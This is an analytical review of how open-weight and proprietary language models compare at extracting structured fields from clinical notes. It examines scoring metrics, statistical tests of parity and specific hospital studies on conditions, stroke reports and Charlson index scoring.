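# Open-weight and proprietary language models for domain-specific information extraction: accuracy, cost and control

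## Information extraction, open-weight models and how results are scored

Information extraction converts free text into set fields, such as a diagnosis marked present or absent, a tumour stage or a date. Hospitals, insurers, laboratories and public offices keep much of their information in letters, notes and reports, which they have to turn into tables before they can count or sort the contents. Programmers used to write new rules or train a new small model for every set of fields. A large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict how a text continues, needs much less preparation, often just a description of the fields in ordinary words.

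With a proprietary model, the developer keeps the weights (the learned numbers that determine the model's output) and customers pay to send text to it. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run the model within the terms of its licence. Spaanderman, Prathaban and colleagues (2025) noted in *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* that most early medical studies relied on commercial cloud models. Researchers then moved towards open-weight models because they were concerned about patient privacy. Whether a hospital loses accuracy by making the same move depends partly on how researchers measure accuracy, and they can make many mistakes in measuring it.

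### From a note to a row in a table

Take an invented clinical note:

> 68-year-old woman with shortness of breath. Hypertension, type 2 diabetes on metformin. Never had a stroke. Father died of colon cancer. Chest CT 3 March 2026: 2.1 cm nodule, right upper lobe.

A researcher wants six fields from it. Hypertension, diabetes, stroke and cancer are each true or false for the patient, and the other two fields are the size of the nodule in millimetres and the date of the scan. Software places the note inside a prompt, the text that the model receives as input. The prompt lists the six fields with their permitted values, gives a rule for missing information and requests the result in JSON, a plain-text format of named fields that any programming language can load. A prompt with instructions only is zero-shot. If the researcher adds a few sample notes with their correct answers, it becomes few-shot.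 The model might return this:

```
{"hypertension": true, "diabetes": true, "stroke": false,
 "cancer": true, "nodule_mm": 21, "ct_date": "2026-03-03"}
```

A software parser checks that the output is valid JSON with all six fields and the right type of value in each, then writes a row to the table. To score the model, the researcher compares that row with the reference standard, the labels that a human gave the same note. Five fields match, but the sixth is wrong because the model entered "true" for cancer when the patient's father had it and the patient has no such diagnosis. The parser cannot catch this error because "true" is a valid value for that field.

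*ClinBench*, by Villanueva-Miranda, Gu and colleagues, presents a testing framework built around the same sequence: documents, a prompt generated from a list of fields, a model, validation of the JSON and scoring. Without the structured prompt, the F1 score (explained below) of OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 0.92 to 0.46, and that of the older GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 0.90 to 0.24. Some of that loss may come from outputs that couldn't be parsed rather than from misread documents. Either way, comparing two models also means comparing their prompts, unless the researchers hold the prompt fixed or tune it equally hard for both.

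Researchers can also ask a model one question at a time. In *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues (2026) at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) wrote a separate prompt for each of 29 conditions in each of 380 notes and ran 46 models, producing more than half a million answers. The answers were free text, so the team used another language model to reduce each one to yes or no, which could introduce errors. Three alternative models agreed closely with the converting model, but the team did not check the conversions by hand at scale, and all four models could misread a phrase in the same way.

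### Open weights, open source and where the model runs

The G7 (2026) set out four tiers of openness in a non-binding reference document from its digital and technology ministers. "Open Source AI with Open Data" comes with the weights, the code to run the model, the code that trained it and the full training data. "Open Source AI" comes with the same, except that a description may replace data the developer cannot legally or technically share. "Open Weights AI" comes with the weights and the code to run them, under a licence that does not restrict use. "Weights Available AI" comes with the same files as "Open Weights AI", but its licence restricts use, for instance by barring commercial applications or certain countries. Researchers who test models on documents generally call any model with downloadable weights open-weight, whichever tier it belongs to.

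Very few of these models are open source in the strict sense. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires the complete training code and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. None of the sixteen notable open releases examined in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) supplied that information about data. A hospital that downloads such a model can run and alter it but cannot find out which texts it was trained on, and this also matters for testing.

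Customers usually access a proprietary model through an API, an interface for sending text to a hosted model, and pay per unit of text. The documents leave the institution, and the vendor decides which versions stay on sale. A hosting company can offer an open-weight model in much the same way. For example, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists results for Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, as run on the servers of the hosting firm Fireworks. Documents still leave the institution, but the customer can take the same weights to a different host. In local deployment, the institution runs the model on hardware it controls, and the text stays inside the institution. Spaanderman and colleagues did this for hospital reports, using between 1 and 16 high-end Nvidia H100 processors depending on the model's size.

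Researchers can run open-weight models on their own computers or in a commercial cloud, and a single study may do both. Mukherjee and colleagues ran most of their open-weight models on the NIH's own computing cluster but ran the largest, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights, on Amazon's cloud. They used the GPT and Claude models through Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds.

Access to the weights also allows an institution to change the model. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples of the task. Distillation means fine-tuning a smaller model on labels that a stronger one produced. Quantisation means storing the weights with fewer bits, so the model needs less memory.

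### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose the reference standard for a set of notes contains 10 conditions marked as present. A model finds 8 of them, misses 2 and adds 2 that the patients do not have. Precision, the share of extracted items that are right, is 8 out of 10, or 0.8. Recall, the share of true items that the model found, is also 8 out of 10. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

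F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 / 1.6 = 0.8

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a model cannot get a good F1 by marking everything as present. One very small model in the NIH test marked almost everything as present, with a recall of 100% and a precision of 15.1%. Its F1 was 26.3%, while an ordinary average would have been 58%.

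F1 doesn't count fields that a model correctly leaves at "absent". Plain accuracy does, which makes it misleading for rare conditions. If 5 of 100 patients have a condition, a program that always outputs "absent" is 95% accurate but misses all 5. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share of present cases and the share of absent cases that the model gets right, so the same program scores 50%. Spaanderman and colleagues used balanced accuracy for categories, plain accuracy for numbers and a measure of similarity in meaning for free-text fields. Their 0.8 therefore measures something different from an F1 of 0.8, and comparing such scores is not a sound way to rank models across studies.

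When a model extracts several fields, researchers must also decide how to combine the scores. Suppose 100 patients have hypertension, and a model finds 90 of them and adds 10 false cases, for an F1 of 0.9. Drug abuse has 10 true cases, of which the model finds 2 while adding 8 false ones, for an F1 of 0.2. Micro-averaging pools the counts (92 found, 18 missed, 18 false) and gives an F1 of 0.84. Macro-averaging takes the mean of the two F1 scores, which is 0.55. The micro-average therefore describes performance on a typical extracted item, while the macro-average describes performance on a typical field. The choice also matters for real data such as the NIH notes, where hypertension was present 192 times and drug abuse 9 times. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the two averages ranked their 46 models almost identically, so the choice affects how well models appear to perform more than how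 they rank. A hospital that cares about one rare condition should use that condition's own score instead of either average.

Models sometimes refuse, return nothing or produce text that cannot be parsed. Mukherjee and colleagues left these cases out, about 4% of the total. This made little difference for 42 of the models, but one early Qwen model, from the Chinese company Alibaba, gave no usable answer 65% of the time. Its F1 was 58.7% on the answers it did give and 5.4% when the team counted the missing ones as errors.

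### What it means for one model to match another

Researchers often conclude that an open-weight model "matches" a proprietary one, but they don't all mean the same thing by it. Often they mean only that a statistical test found no significant difference. This is weak evidence that the models perform equally well, because a test on too few documents will find no significant difference between almost any two models.

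A stronger claim needs a margin, which *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), a paper on auditing automated decisions, defines as the largest difference that does not matter in practice. The paper requires researchers to set the margin before they see the data. A model is non-inferior to another if the data rule out a loss as large as the margin. Two models are equivalent if the data rule out a difference of that size in either direction, which in practice means that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin. Non-inferiority is the sensible test for a hospital that prefers local deployment for other reasons, since a more accurate local model would also be acceptable. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) sets out the statistics for testing whether a cheaper or simpler model's loss of accuracy against a reference model is tolerable. The size of the margin should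 depend on the use. Two points of accuracy may be trivial when a researcher is assembling a cohort for a study but serious when a clinician will act on the output without anyone checking it first.

Authors who claim that two models perform equally well seldom say beforehand how large a difference they would accept, at least in the related field of model compression. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) audited 16 sources claiming that a compressed model performs as well as the original, and none had declared a numerical margin in advance. Ten used words such as "negligible" or "matches" without a number, and six gave a figure that they had calculated after the evaluation.

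Researchers can also compare a model's score with the agreement between human annotators. Two trained annotators who label the same report will disagree on some fields. Once a model disagrees with the labels no more often than the annotators disagree with each other, a higher score is hard to interpret. Spaanderman and colleagues made this comparison for 15 open-weight models. On Dutch melanoma reports, the best model scored 0.81, compared with 0.76 for agreement between annotators. On Dutch brain-scan reports, it scored 0.85, compared with 0.88 for the annotators.

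The comparison somewhat favors the models, because the team scored them against consensus labels, reached after annotators had settled their disagreements, but compared the annotators with one another before that step. A single annotator scored against the consensus would probably do better than 0.76. Scores also varied widely between fields, which the averages don't show. The model scored 0.97 on whether a melanoma was ulcerated, compared with 0.80 for the annotators, but 0.30 on whether a report was a revision of an earlier one, compared with 0.59 for the annotators. Agreement with humans also doesn't show how the model compares with proprietary ones, which might do as well or better.

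### Why a small test cannot prove equality

Two models can have the same score but get different documents right. For example, if each gets 85 of the same 100 documents right, they might both be right on 80 and both be wrong on 10, with only the first right on 5 and only the second right on the other 5.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the formula for checking. Each document gets a difference of 1 if only the first model was right, −1 if only the second was, and 0 otherwise. The standard error of the average difference is the square root of the variance of these values divided by the number of documents. Here the variance is about 0.10, so the standard error is √(0.10/100), or about 3 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 6 points, each way, so the test is compatible with a true lead of 6 points for either model. Had the 10 disagreements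 split 7 to 3, the first model would have led by 4 points, with an interval from about −2 to +10, and a careless author could still have reported "no significant difference".

At the same rate of disagreement, a test would need nearly 700 documents to bring the 90% interval within a margin of 2 points, even if the observed difference were exactly zero. The test in *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026) was too small for its preset margin of 2 points. Its intervals were so wide that, even if the models had tied, it could have shown equivalence only with margins of at least 2.3 to 2.9 points. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing models, cites earlier work showing that many standard language test sets are also too small to detect the differences that researchers report on them.

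The calculation above pairs the two models' results, which requires knowing which documents each model got right. If a paper reports only the two totals, readers have to treat them as separate samples, which raises the standard error in the example to 5 points and widens the interval to about 10 points each way. Publishing document-level results takes no extra effort and narrows the interval by more than a third.

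Counting fields as if they were documents makes the confidence interval too narrow. Twenty-nine answers about one note are not independent, because a confusing note can cause errors in many of them. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, calls this mistake pseudoreplication, and Miller found that accounting for such grouping tripled the standard error on one reading test. Mukherjee and colleagues correctly accounted for it in F1 by drawing 2,000 random resamples of whole notes and recalculating the score each time. For precision and recall, they used a standard formula that assumes independent answers, so those intervals are probably too narrow.

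### Faulty labels, unequal pools and leaked test data

Adding more documents does not correct errors in the reference standard. If 5% of the yes/no labels are wrong, a perfect model scores 95%. Wrong labels also make models look more alike than they are. If the labelling errors are unrelated to the models' errors, the measured gap in accuracy between two models is the true gap multiplied by 1 − 2*e*, where *e* is the share of wrong labels. With 10% of labels wrong, a true gap of 5 points appears as 4.

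The extent of the problem is often unknown. In the NIH study, a medical student labelled the notes from one hospital and a first-year radiology resident labelled those from the other. A senior radiologist supervised them and spot-checked their work. No note had two independent labels, so the team could not calculate how often the labellers would have disagreed. Spaanderman and colleagues had a single annotator for their liver tumour reports. They revised the labels and the prompt together as each exposed ambiguities in the other. This is good practice for building a working system, but it means that the score on those reports, 0.95 and the highest in the study, partly reflects the team's fitting of the labels and prompt to each other.

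Reporting the best of many models also biases a comparison, because the top score is partly luck. The NIH team tested 42 open-weight models and 4 proprietary ones. If all 46 were equally good and chance moved each score independently by a typical 1 point, the best of the 42 would score on average about 2.2 points above its true level, and the best of the 4 about 1 point above. The open-weight group would then win by a little over a point just because it had more models. The real advantage is smaller, because every model worked on the same notes and many of the 42 were too small to compete, but claims of parity often depend on gaps of about this size. Trying several prompts adds to the bias. Spaanderman and colleagues combined 15 models with 6 ways of prompting and reported the highest-ranked pair for each set of reports, which slightly inflates that pair's score relative to the human benchmark.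 Choosing the model and prompt on one set of documents and scoring them on another avoids this bias.

A model's training data may include the test documents. Of the 380 notes in the NIH study, 200 came from MIMIC-IV-Note, a collection of hospital notes available to researchers, and Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledged that some of the models may have trained on it. They found that the effects of model family, size and release date remained after accounting for which hospital each note came from. This supports the overall trends but can't rule out that a particular model trained on the notes. The other 180 notes had never been public, which guards against this problem. A hospital can get the same protection by testing models on its own unpublished records.

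Some evidence suggests that public benchmarks overstate the abilities of open-weight models in particular. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that they trailed the best proprietary models by roughly 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Leaked test data could explain this difference, but so could developers tuning their models towards well-known tests, or private benchmarks covering harder skills.

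### How the two kinds of model stand in late 2026

The strongest public models are proprietary, and the best open-weight models follow some months behind. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag by looking up when a proprietary model first reached the same score on a general capability index. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which a proprietary model had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. On Epoch AI's index, the average lag in early 2026 was four months, but Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer lag on cybersecurity tasks.

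None of these indices measures extraction from clinical notes, where the gap could be wider or absent. They do help show how outdated the evidence is. The NIH study appeared in November 2026, but its proprietary models were GPT-4, GPT-4o and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all at least two years old by then. Epoch AI scores the November 2024 version of GPT-4o at 129 and the open-weight Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, at 152. An institution choosing a model now can download one with far more general capability than the proprietary models in the NIH study, or buy a proprietary one that is stronger still.

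## Head-to-head tests on medical records without task-specific training

Doctors who clear a blocked brain artery after a stroke describe the procedure in a free-text report, but stroke registries need the details as separate fields. Lehnen, Dorn and colleagues (2024), in *Data Extraction from Free-Text Reports on Mechanical Thrombectomy in Acute Ischemic Stroke*, prompted GPT-4 to extract 28 fields from each of 100 German reports. GPT-4 got 2,631 of the 2,800 entries right (94.0%), compared with 1,788 (63.9%) for GPT-3.5. Lehnen, Kürsch and colleagues (2025), in *Llama 3.1 405B Is Comparable to GPT-4 for Extraction of Data*, gave the same reports and prompt to Llama 3.1 405B, then Meta's largest open-weight model. It got 2,619 entries right (93.5%), while smaller open-weight models scored between 82.6% and 90.6%. The team reused the earlier GPT-4 results and a prompt tuned for GPT-4, which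 may have put Llama at a disadvantage. Llama was more accurate than GPT-4 on clot-dissolving drugs (97 reports correct against 88) but less accurate on stents inside the skull (88 against 100). The hospital could not run a model of that size itself, so it sent anonymised reports to a hosting service.

Two studies published in November 2026 compared many more models, one on American hospital notes and the other on Swiss diagnosis lists.

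### Forty-six models on 380 hospital notes

Hospitals store diagnoses as billing codes, but Mukherjee and colleagues point out that coding differs between institutions and that coders often leave out secondary diagnoses. Clinical notes are a fuller source if a model can read them reliably. The NIH team used 380 notes, which were admission notes from its own hospital and discharge notes from a Boston hospital. Human labelers marked the condition as present in 1,666 of the 11,020 note-condition pairs, or about 15%.

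The table shows eight of the 46 models, with scores in per cent. The number in an open-weight model's name is its size in billions of weights, and "VL" marks a version that also accepts images.

| Model | Weights | Recall | Precision | F1 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | open | 75.6 | 69.7 | 72.5 (70.9–74.2) |
| Qwen 2 72B | open | 68.5 | 76.7 | 72.4 (70.6–74.0) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | proprietary | 66.7 | 78.8 | 72.2 (70.5–73.9) |
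| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | proprietary | 66.2 | 78.5 | 71.8 (70.0–73.6) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | open | 78.5 | 65.1 | 71.2 (69.7–72.8) |
| GPT-4o | proprietary | 64.4 | 78.5 | 70.7 (68.8–72.5) |
| Qwen 2 VL 72B | open | 62.3 | 81.2 | 70.5 (68.7–72.3) |
| GPT-4 | proprietary | 60.9 | 83.1 | 70.3 (68.4–72.2) |

Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that the larger open-weight models performed on par with the proprietary ones or better, and their data give good support for "on par". The team published an interval for each model but not for the difference between models. If the scores of Llama 3.3 70B and the better Claude model are treated as independent, the interval for the difference (Llama minus Claude) runs from roughly −2 to +3 points. The true interval is probably narrower because both models read the same notes. Llama is therefore unlikely to be more than about 2 points worse. Eight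 of the 42 open-weight models, all with at least 70 billion weights, scored above 70%, so the tie is not just luck from picking the best one.

The claim that Llama 3.3 70B is better than GPT-4 is harder to defend. It led by 2.2 points, but the same rough calculation gives a range from just below zero to nearly 5 points, and choosing the top scorer from a large pool matters for this claim.

All four proprietary models and the eight best open-weight ones scored between 70.3% and 72.5%, a surprisingly narrow range for models from four developers. One explanation is that the labels, the prompt or the vagueness of some conditions limited all their scores. "Other neurologic disorders", for example, was present in 168 notes and leaves much to the reader's judgement. Scores were much higher on clear-cut conditions. The GPT and Claude models averaged about 93% on hypertension, and on HIV they matched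 the labels on all 12 cases with no false positives. If there was such a limit, the test could not show whether one model that reached it reads notes better than another.

### Equal F1, different errors

GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B differ by less than a point in F1, but a hospital would get quite different tables from them. If 1,000 conditions are truly present, GPT-4 would find 609 of them at its recall of 60.9%. At its precision of 83.1%, it would mark about 733 conditions as present (609 / 0.831), of which 124 would be false. Llama 3.1 70B would find 785 and mark about 1,206 as present (785 / 0.651), of which 421 would be false.

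| Per 1,000 conditions truly present | GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Found | 609 | 785 |
| Missed | 391 | 215 |
| Marked as present but absent | 124 | 421 |
| F1 | 70.3% | 71.2% |

Llama finds 176 more true conditions than GPT-4 but also reports 297 more false ones. GPT-4 makes fewer errors in total (515 against 636), so its overall accuracy would be higher, at about 92% against 90%.

Which table is more useful depends on whether anyone will check it. If a researcher wants a group of patients who all have heart failure and nobody will check the list, GPT-4 is the better choice, because about one in six of its entries would be wrong, compared with about one in three of Llama's. If a nurse checks every condition that the model marks, Llama's higher recall matters more, because the nurse can remove false entries but will never see the missed ones. The nurse would make 473 extra checks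 to find 176 extra conditions, or fewer than three checks for each. Wihl, Rosenkranz and colleagues (2025), in *Data extraction from free-text stroke CT reports*, similarly prefer precision for a study with strict entry criteria and recall for spotting critical incidents. *Tradeoffs between accuracy measures for electronic health care data algorithms* (2012) reviews the reasons for putting one measure of accuracy ahead of another, a problem that predates language models.

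Either model would miscount how common the conditions are. For every 1,000 actual cases, GPT-4 would count 733 and Llama 1,206. Unchecked counts could therefore make a hospital's patients look healthier than they are with GPT-4, or sicker with Llama.

These profiles don't match the division between open and proprietary models. The large Llama models in the table lean towards recall, but Qwen 2 VL 72B behaves much like GPT-4. For every 1,000 conditions present, it finds 623 and adds 144 false ones. A hospital that needs high precision can get it from a model it runs itself.

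### What changed with size and release date

Mukherjee and colleagues fitted logistic regressions to the open-weight models' answers, using model family, size, release date and note length as predictors. Larger size was associated with much higher precision but almost no change in recall. The coefficients imply that a tenfold increase in size multiplies the odds that a condition the model marks is truly present by about 3.6, and the odds that it finds a condition that is present by only about 1.06. Such an increase would raise a precision of 40% to about 70%, but would add only one point to a recall of 70%.

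Small models tend to find the conditions in a record but also mark many that are not there. *A Large Language Model Leaderboard for Clinical Note Entity Extraction* (Martin, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in records from a Calgary hospital. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters had nearly the same recall as one with 70 billion (0.97 and 0.96) but lower precision (0.4 and 0.7).

The benefit of model size seems to level off at the top of the range. Llama 3.1 scored 63.4% with 8 billion parameters, 71.2% with 70 billion and 71.5% with 405 billion. Going from 70 billion to 405 billion takes almost six times the memory, and the gain is well within the margin of error. However, scores would level off in the same way if the labels limited how high any model could score.

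Newer open-weight models had higher precision, somewhat lower recall and higher F1 on average than older ones of the same size. A hospital can still get a lower score by upgrading to the next version of a model. Qwen 2.5 72B, for example, scored 67.9%, down from 72.4% for Qwen 2 72B, because recall fell by 10 points and precision rose by only 4. The proprietary models' results changed little with release date, but two models per family are hardly enough to measure a trend.

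Mukherjee and colleagues were surprised to find that open-weight models did better on longer notes, even after the regression accounted for which hospital the notes came from. The proprietary models did about equally well at any length. The team suggests that long notes may repeat information or state it more explicitly. Earlier work had found the opposite, so it would be unwise to plan around this result.

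### Drug abuse and other rare conditions

The largest gap in the study was on drug abuse, where average F1 was 11.6% for the Llama family and 18.2% for the Qwen family, compared with 77.0% for Claude and 76.2% for GPT. Taken at face value, these scores would rule out open-weight models for a task that matters to many hospitals.

The averages cover 13 Llama and 29 Qwen models, however, including old ones and some with fewer than 2 billion weights that mark nearly everything as present. Marking too much lowers F1 far more on a rare condition than on a common one. Hypertension was present in 192 of the 380 notes, so a program that always answers "yes" gets an F1 of 67% on it. Drug abuse was present in only 9, and the same program gets under 5%. The open families' averages follow the same pattern, at 77% and 80% on hypertension and far lower on drug abuse. The GPT and Claude averages include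 no small models.

There were also only nine cases, so a single missed patient changes recall by 11 points, and the 95% interval for Claude runs from 52% to 90%. Even so, the small number of cases can't by itself explain such a wide gap between the families. The family averages don't show how Llama 3.3 70B or Qwen 2 72B did, and the overall F1 is little help because drug abuse accounts for about half a per cent of the true conditions.

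A separate test suggests that large open-weight models can recognise drug use. In *Enhancing Substance Use Detection in Clinical Notes with Large Language Models*, Harel-Canada, Salimian and colleagues (2025) tested models on discharge summaries from the same Boston hospital. A 70-billion-weight Llama model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had adapted for step-by-step reasoning scored an F1 of 0.871 with instructions only. GPT-4o, also without task-specific training, scored 0.885, and the best general-purpose model with 8 billion weights scored 0.706. The task was easier than the NIH one because the models read single sentences, averaging 17 words, and about half of the sentences mentioned drugs. In the full notes, fewer than 2% of sentences did, which gives a model far more chances to raise a false alarm. The large open-weight models are therefore unlikely to do as badly as their family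 averages, but a hospital interested in drug abuse would still have to test its chosen model on whole notes.

### How far the NIH result carries

The open-weight and proprietary models in the NIH study are about the same age, so the comparison is fair for 2023 and 2024, but it is weak evidence about today's models.

The labels are a more serious problem because each note was labeled only once, so the reliability of the labels can't be checked. If two experienced physicians would have agreed with each other at an F1 of about 75%, the leading models are close to the best possible score. If the physicians would have reached 95%, all of the models are poor. Whether to use any of these models without a human check depends on which is true.

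All 46 models also received the same fixed prompt, which may have suited some better than others. The prompt did not tell the models to separate conditions active at admission from those mentioned only as history. One model could therefore count a patient's ulcer from twenty years ago as a yes and another as a no, without either misreading the note. Some of the difference between GPT-4's low recall and Llama's high recall could come from such differences in interpretation. If so, adding a sentence to the prompt might change the error profiles in the table above at no cost.

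### The Charlson index from German diagnosis lists

Borcard, Calek and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing large language models for reliable automatic Charlson Comorbidity Index scoring*, tested whether written instructions help. The Charlson index adds up points for 17 categories of disease, with more points for more serious ones. Researchers use the total to predict mortality and to compare groups of patients fairly. Scoring by hand requires going through every diagnosis a patient has. At an orthopaedic hospital in Zurich, the team gave the German free-text diagnosis lists of 200 patients to 12 open-weight models on the hospital's own hardware and to 5 commercial models. The prompt also supplied the points for the patient's age.

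Two surgeons and a chiropractor scored each patient independently, then agreed on a consensus score, which served as the reference standard. They had first practised on 100 cases and used them to write guidelines. Each model ran once with the guidelines in its prompt and once without. The paper describes the 100 practice cases both as a "subset" and as a separate pilot dataset, so it is unclear whether some of the test patients were also used to write the guidelines.

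A model had to match the consensus total exactly to count as right. Kappa, the second measure, removes the agreement that would arise by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement here was about 15%, so an accuracy of 0.785 becomes a kappa of (0.785 − 0.147) / 0.853, or about 0.75.

| Model | Guidelines | Accuracy | Kappa | Accuracy, sickest group |
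|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B (open-weight) | yes | 0.785 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (open-weight) | no | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5 (proprietary) | no | 0.745 | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 (proprietary) | yes | 0.695 | 0.64 | 0.34 |

OpenAI made both models but released the weights of only GPT-OSS-120B. At its best, GPT-OSS-120B scored 157 of the 200 patients correctly and GPT-5 scored 149. A lead of 8 patients is weak evidence that the open-weight model is more accurate. If the two models differed on 30 patients, with GPT-OSS-120B right on 19 and GPT-5 on 11, equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five. GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller commercial model from OpenAI, was more accurate than GPT-5. It reached 0.76 with guidelines, 5 patients behind GPT-OSS-120B.

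The choice of model mattered much more than whether its weights were open. The open-weight models scored from 0.34 to 0.785 and the commercial ones from 0.49 to 0.76. A hospital that picked an open-weight model without testing it could have ended up with one that did far worse than any of the commercial models.

The human raters still did better than the models. Pairs of raters gave the same score to 84–89% of patients (kappa 0.81–0.87). A single rater would probably have done even better if scored against the consensus, as the models were.

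#### The sickest patients

The team drew 50 patients from each of four classes on the scale that anaesthetists use to grade fitness for surgery. In the healthiest class, where 43 of the 50 patients were under 50 years old, every set-up in the table got at least 49 right. There was little to extract because most young and healthy patients have no points to add. In the sickest class, GPT-OSS-120B with guidelines got 28 right, and the other three set-ups got between 17 and 23. The human raters also agreed less on these patients, but the raters' scores were still closely correlated.

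The overall accuracy therefore depends heavily on the equal mix of classes. On a ward of very ill patients, the best set-up could get the total wrong for roughly half of them, and adjusting for illness matters most for these patients. The errors were often small, since both models in their better set-ups reproduced about 93% of the variation in scores. Small errors matter less when scores are averaged over thousands of patients than when patients need a certain score to enter a trial.

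#### Where the errors came from

The three raters reviewed every case in which a model had disagreed with their consensus. Of the 43 disagreements for GPT-OSS-120B with guidelines, they judged the model right in 11 and the consensus right in 22, and could not settle the other 10. For GPT-5 without guidelines, the corresponding figures were 17, 22 and 12. Each model therefore made 22 confirmed errors in 200 patients, so the open-weight model no longer leads. The raters knew which score came from the model and were judging their own earlier work, which probably biased them against the models. They also reviewed only disagreements, so they would have missed any mistake that a model shared with the consensus.

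Across the set-ups, between 42% and 58% of disagreements came from applying the rules of the index wrongly, and between 12% and 29% from misreading the list. Addition errors made up at most 10%. The remaining 22% to 32% had no right answer because the list was too vague. For instance, "renal insufficiency" without a stage may or may not earn two points. Borcard and colleagues conclude that the quality of the records limits performance more than the models' reasoning does. Their breakdown doesn't really support this, since misapplied rules caused far more disagreements than vague lists did.

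### Why guidelines helped one model and not the other

With guidelines, GPT-OSS-120B scored 13 more patients correctly and GPT-5 scored 10 fewer. Most of both changes came from the sickest class, where GPT-OSS-120B scored 10 more patients correctly and GPT-5 scored 6 fewer.

Borcard and colleagues suggest that guidelines add little because the strongest proprietary models can already apply the rules without them. That could explain why GPT-5 didn't improve, but not why it got worse. Another explanation, so far untested, involves the Charlson index, which has several versions that assign different points to the same disease. The team never specified which one to use, so GPT-5 may have applied one version consistently without the guidelines, then mixed in parts of another when given them.

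The changes may also be mostly noise. Borcard and colleagues found no significant effect of the guidelines on GPT-OSS-120B (P = 0.68). That P value presumably comes from comparing the scores themselves, since a paired test of exact matches with a net gain of 13 patients would have given a value below 0.3. GPT-5's loss of 10 could also be due to chance, unless its two runs gave the same result for nearly every other patient. We can't tell from these data whether the two models really responded differently, or why. Nor can we conclude that guidelines help open-weight models and hinder proprietary ones, because GPT-4.1-mini did better than GPT-5 while using them.

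Wihl and colleagues ran a cleaner test of guidelines at a hospital in Munich. They had GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B look for ten findings, such as a bleed or a blocked artery, in German reports of brain scans after suspected strokes. The guidelines were based on cases on which two human annotators had disagreed. Under these guidelines, for example, calcified plaque does not count as a narrowed artery, and an old stroke does not count as a new one. The guidelines raised Llama's precision from 0.78 to 0.86 and GPT-4o's from 0.86 to 0.95 on the 200 reports used to write them, while recall stayed at 0.98 or above. GPT-4o's precision also rose on 100 new reports, from 0.83 to 0.95 in one setting and from 0.86 to 0.93 in another, though only the first change was statistically significant.

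So guidelines can help a proprietary model too. The Munich and Zurich results may differ because of what the guidelines contained. The rules of the Charlson index are published and probably appeared many times in a large model's training data. The Munich team made its own decision about plaque, which no model could have applied unless the guidelines stated it. If this explanation is right, written guidelines help most where the fields depend on local conventions, whichever kind of model a hospital uses.

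The Munich study is also evidence against parity, because GPT-4o beat Llama 3.3 70B in every matched comparison. On the fresh reports with guidelines, both models had a recall of 0.98, but precision was 0.95 for GPT-4o and 0.74 for Llama. The abstract gives Llama's precision as 0.94 but also reports that it never exceeded 0.86, so 0.74 is more likely to be right. Wihl and colleagues ran a compressed version of Llama to fit it on a single graphics card, and the full version might have done better.

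A newer proprietary model, GPT-5.2, also did better than open-weight models at scoring the Charlson index. In *Evaluation of Small and Large Language Models* (Di Maio, Stopper and colleagues, 2026), its scores for 101 orthopaedic patients in Milan agreed significantly more closely with the average of two surgeons' scores than did those of any of three open-weight models, the largest of which had 70 billion weights. The study did not test GPT-OSS-120B, the one open-weight model that had kept up in Zurich.

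## Whether newer proprietary models lead on harder extraction tasks

In the Milan test, a recent proprietary model beat three open-weight ones. But most findings of parity involve proprietary models that their developers have since replaced. In *CaseReportBench*, Zhang et al. (2025) found that Qwen2.5, an open-weight model with 7 billion weights, extracted details from published case reports better than GPT-4o. *Benchmarking large language models for clinical data extraction from Portuguese medical notes* included only one proprietary model, GPT-4o mini, a small model from July 2024. ClinBench (Villanueva-Miranda et al., 2025) covered 11 models, none released after July 2024. Proprietary models still lead general rankings, so a hospital might expect the newest ones to lead on extraction too.

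A newer model can also be worse at extraction. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2026) reports a Stanford test in which 12 models answered ten yes/no questions about each of 100 notes from a clinic for interstitial lung disease, a group of conditions that scar or inflame the lungs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 92.0%, compared with 95.5% for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, also new at the time, scored 90.6%. The Stanford team suggests that extra training may have made the newer models worse at following strict instructions to answer only "yes" or "no".

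GPT-OSS-120B, run on local hardware, scored highest at 97.5%, just ahead of OpenAI's proprietary o1 at 97.3%. The open-weight model had the advantage of being newer. The team ran the proprietary models in February and March 2025 and GPT-OSS-120B after its release that August.

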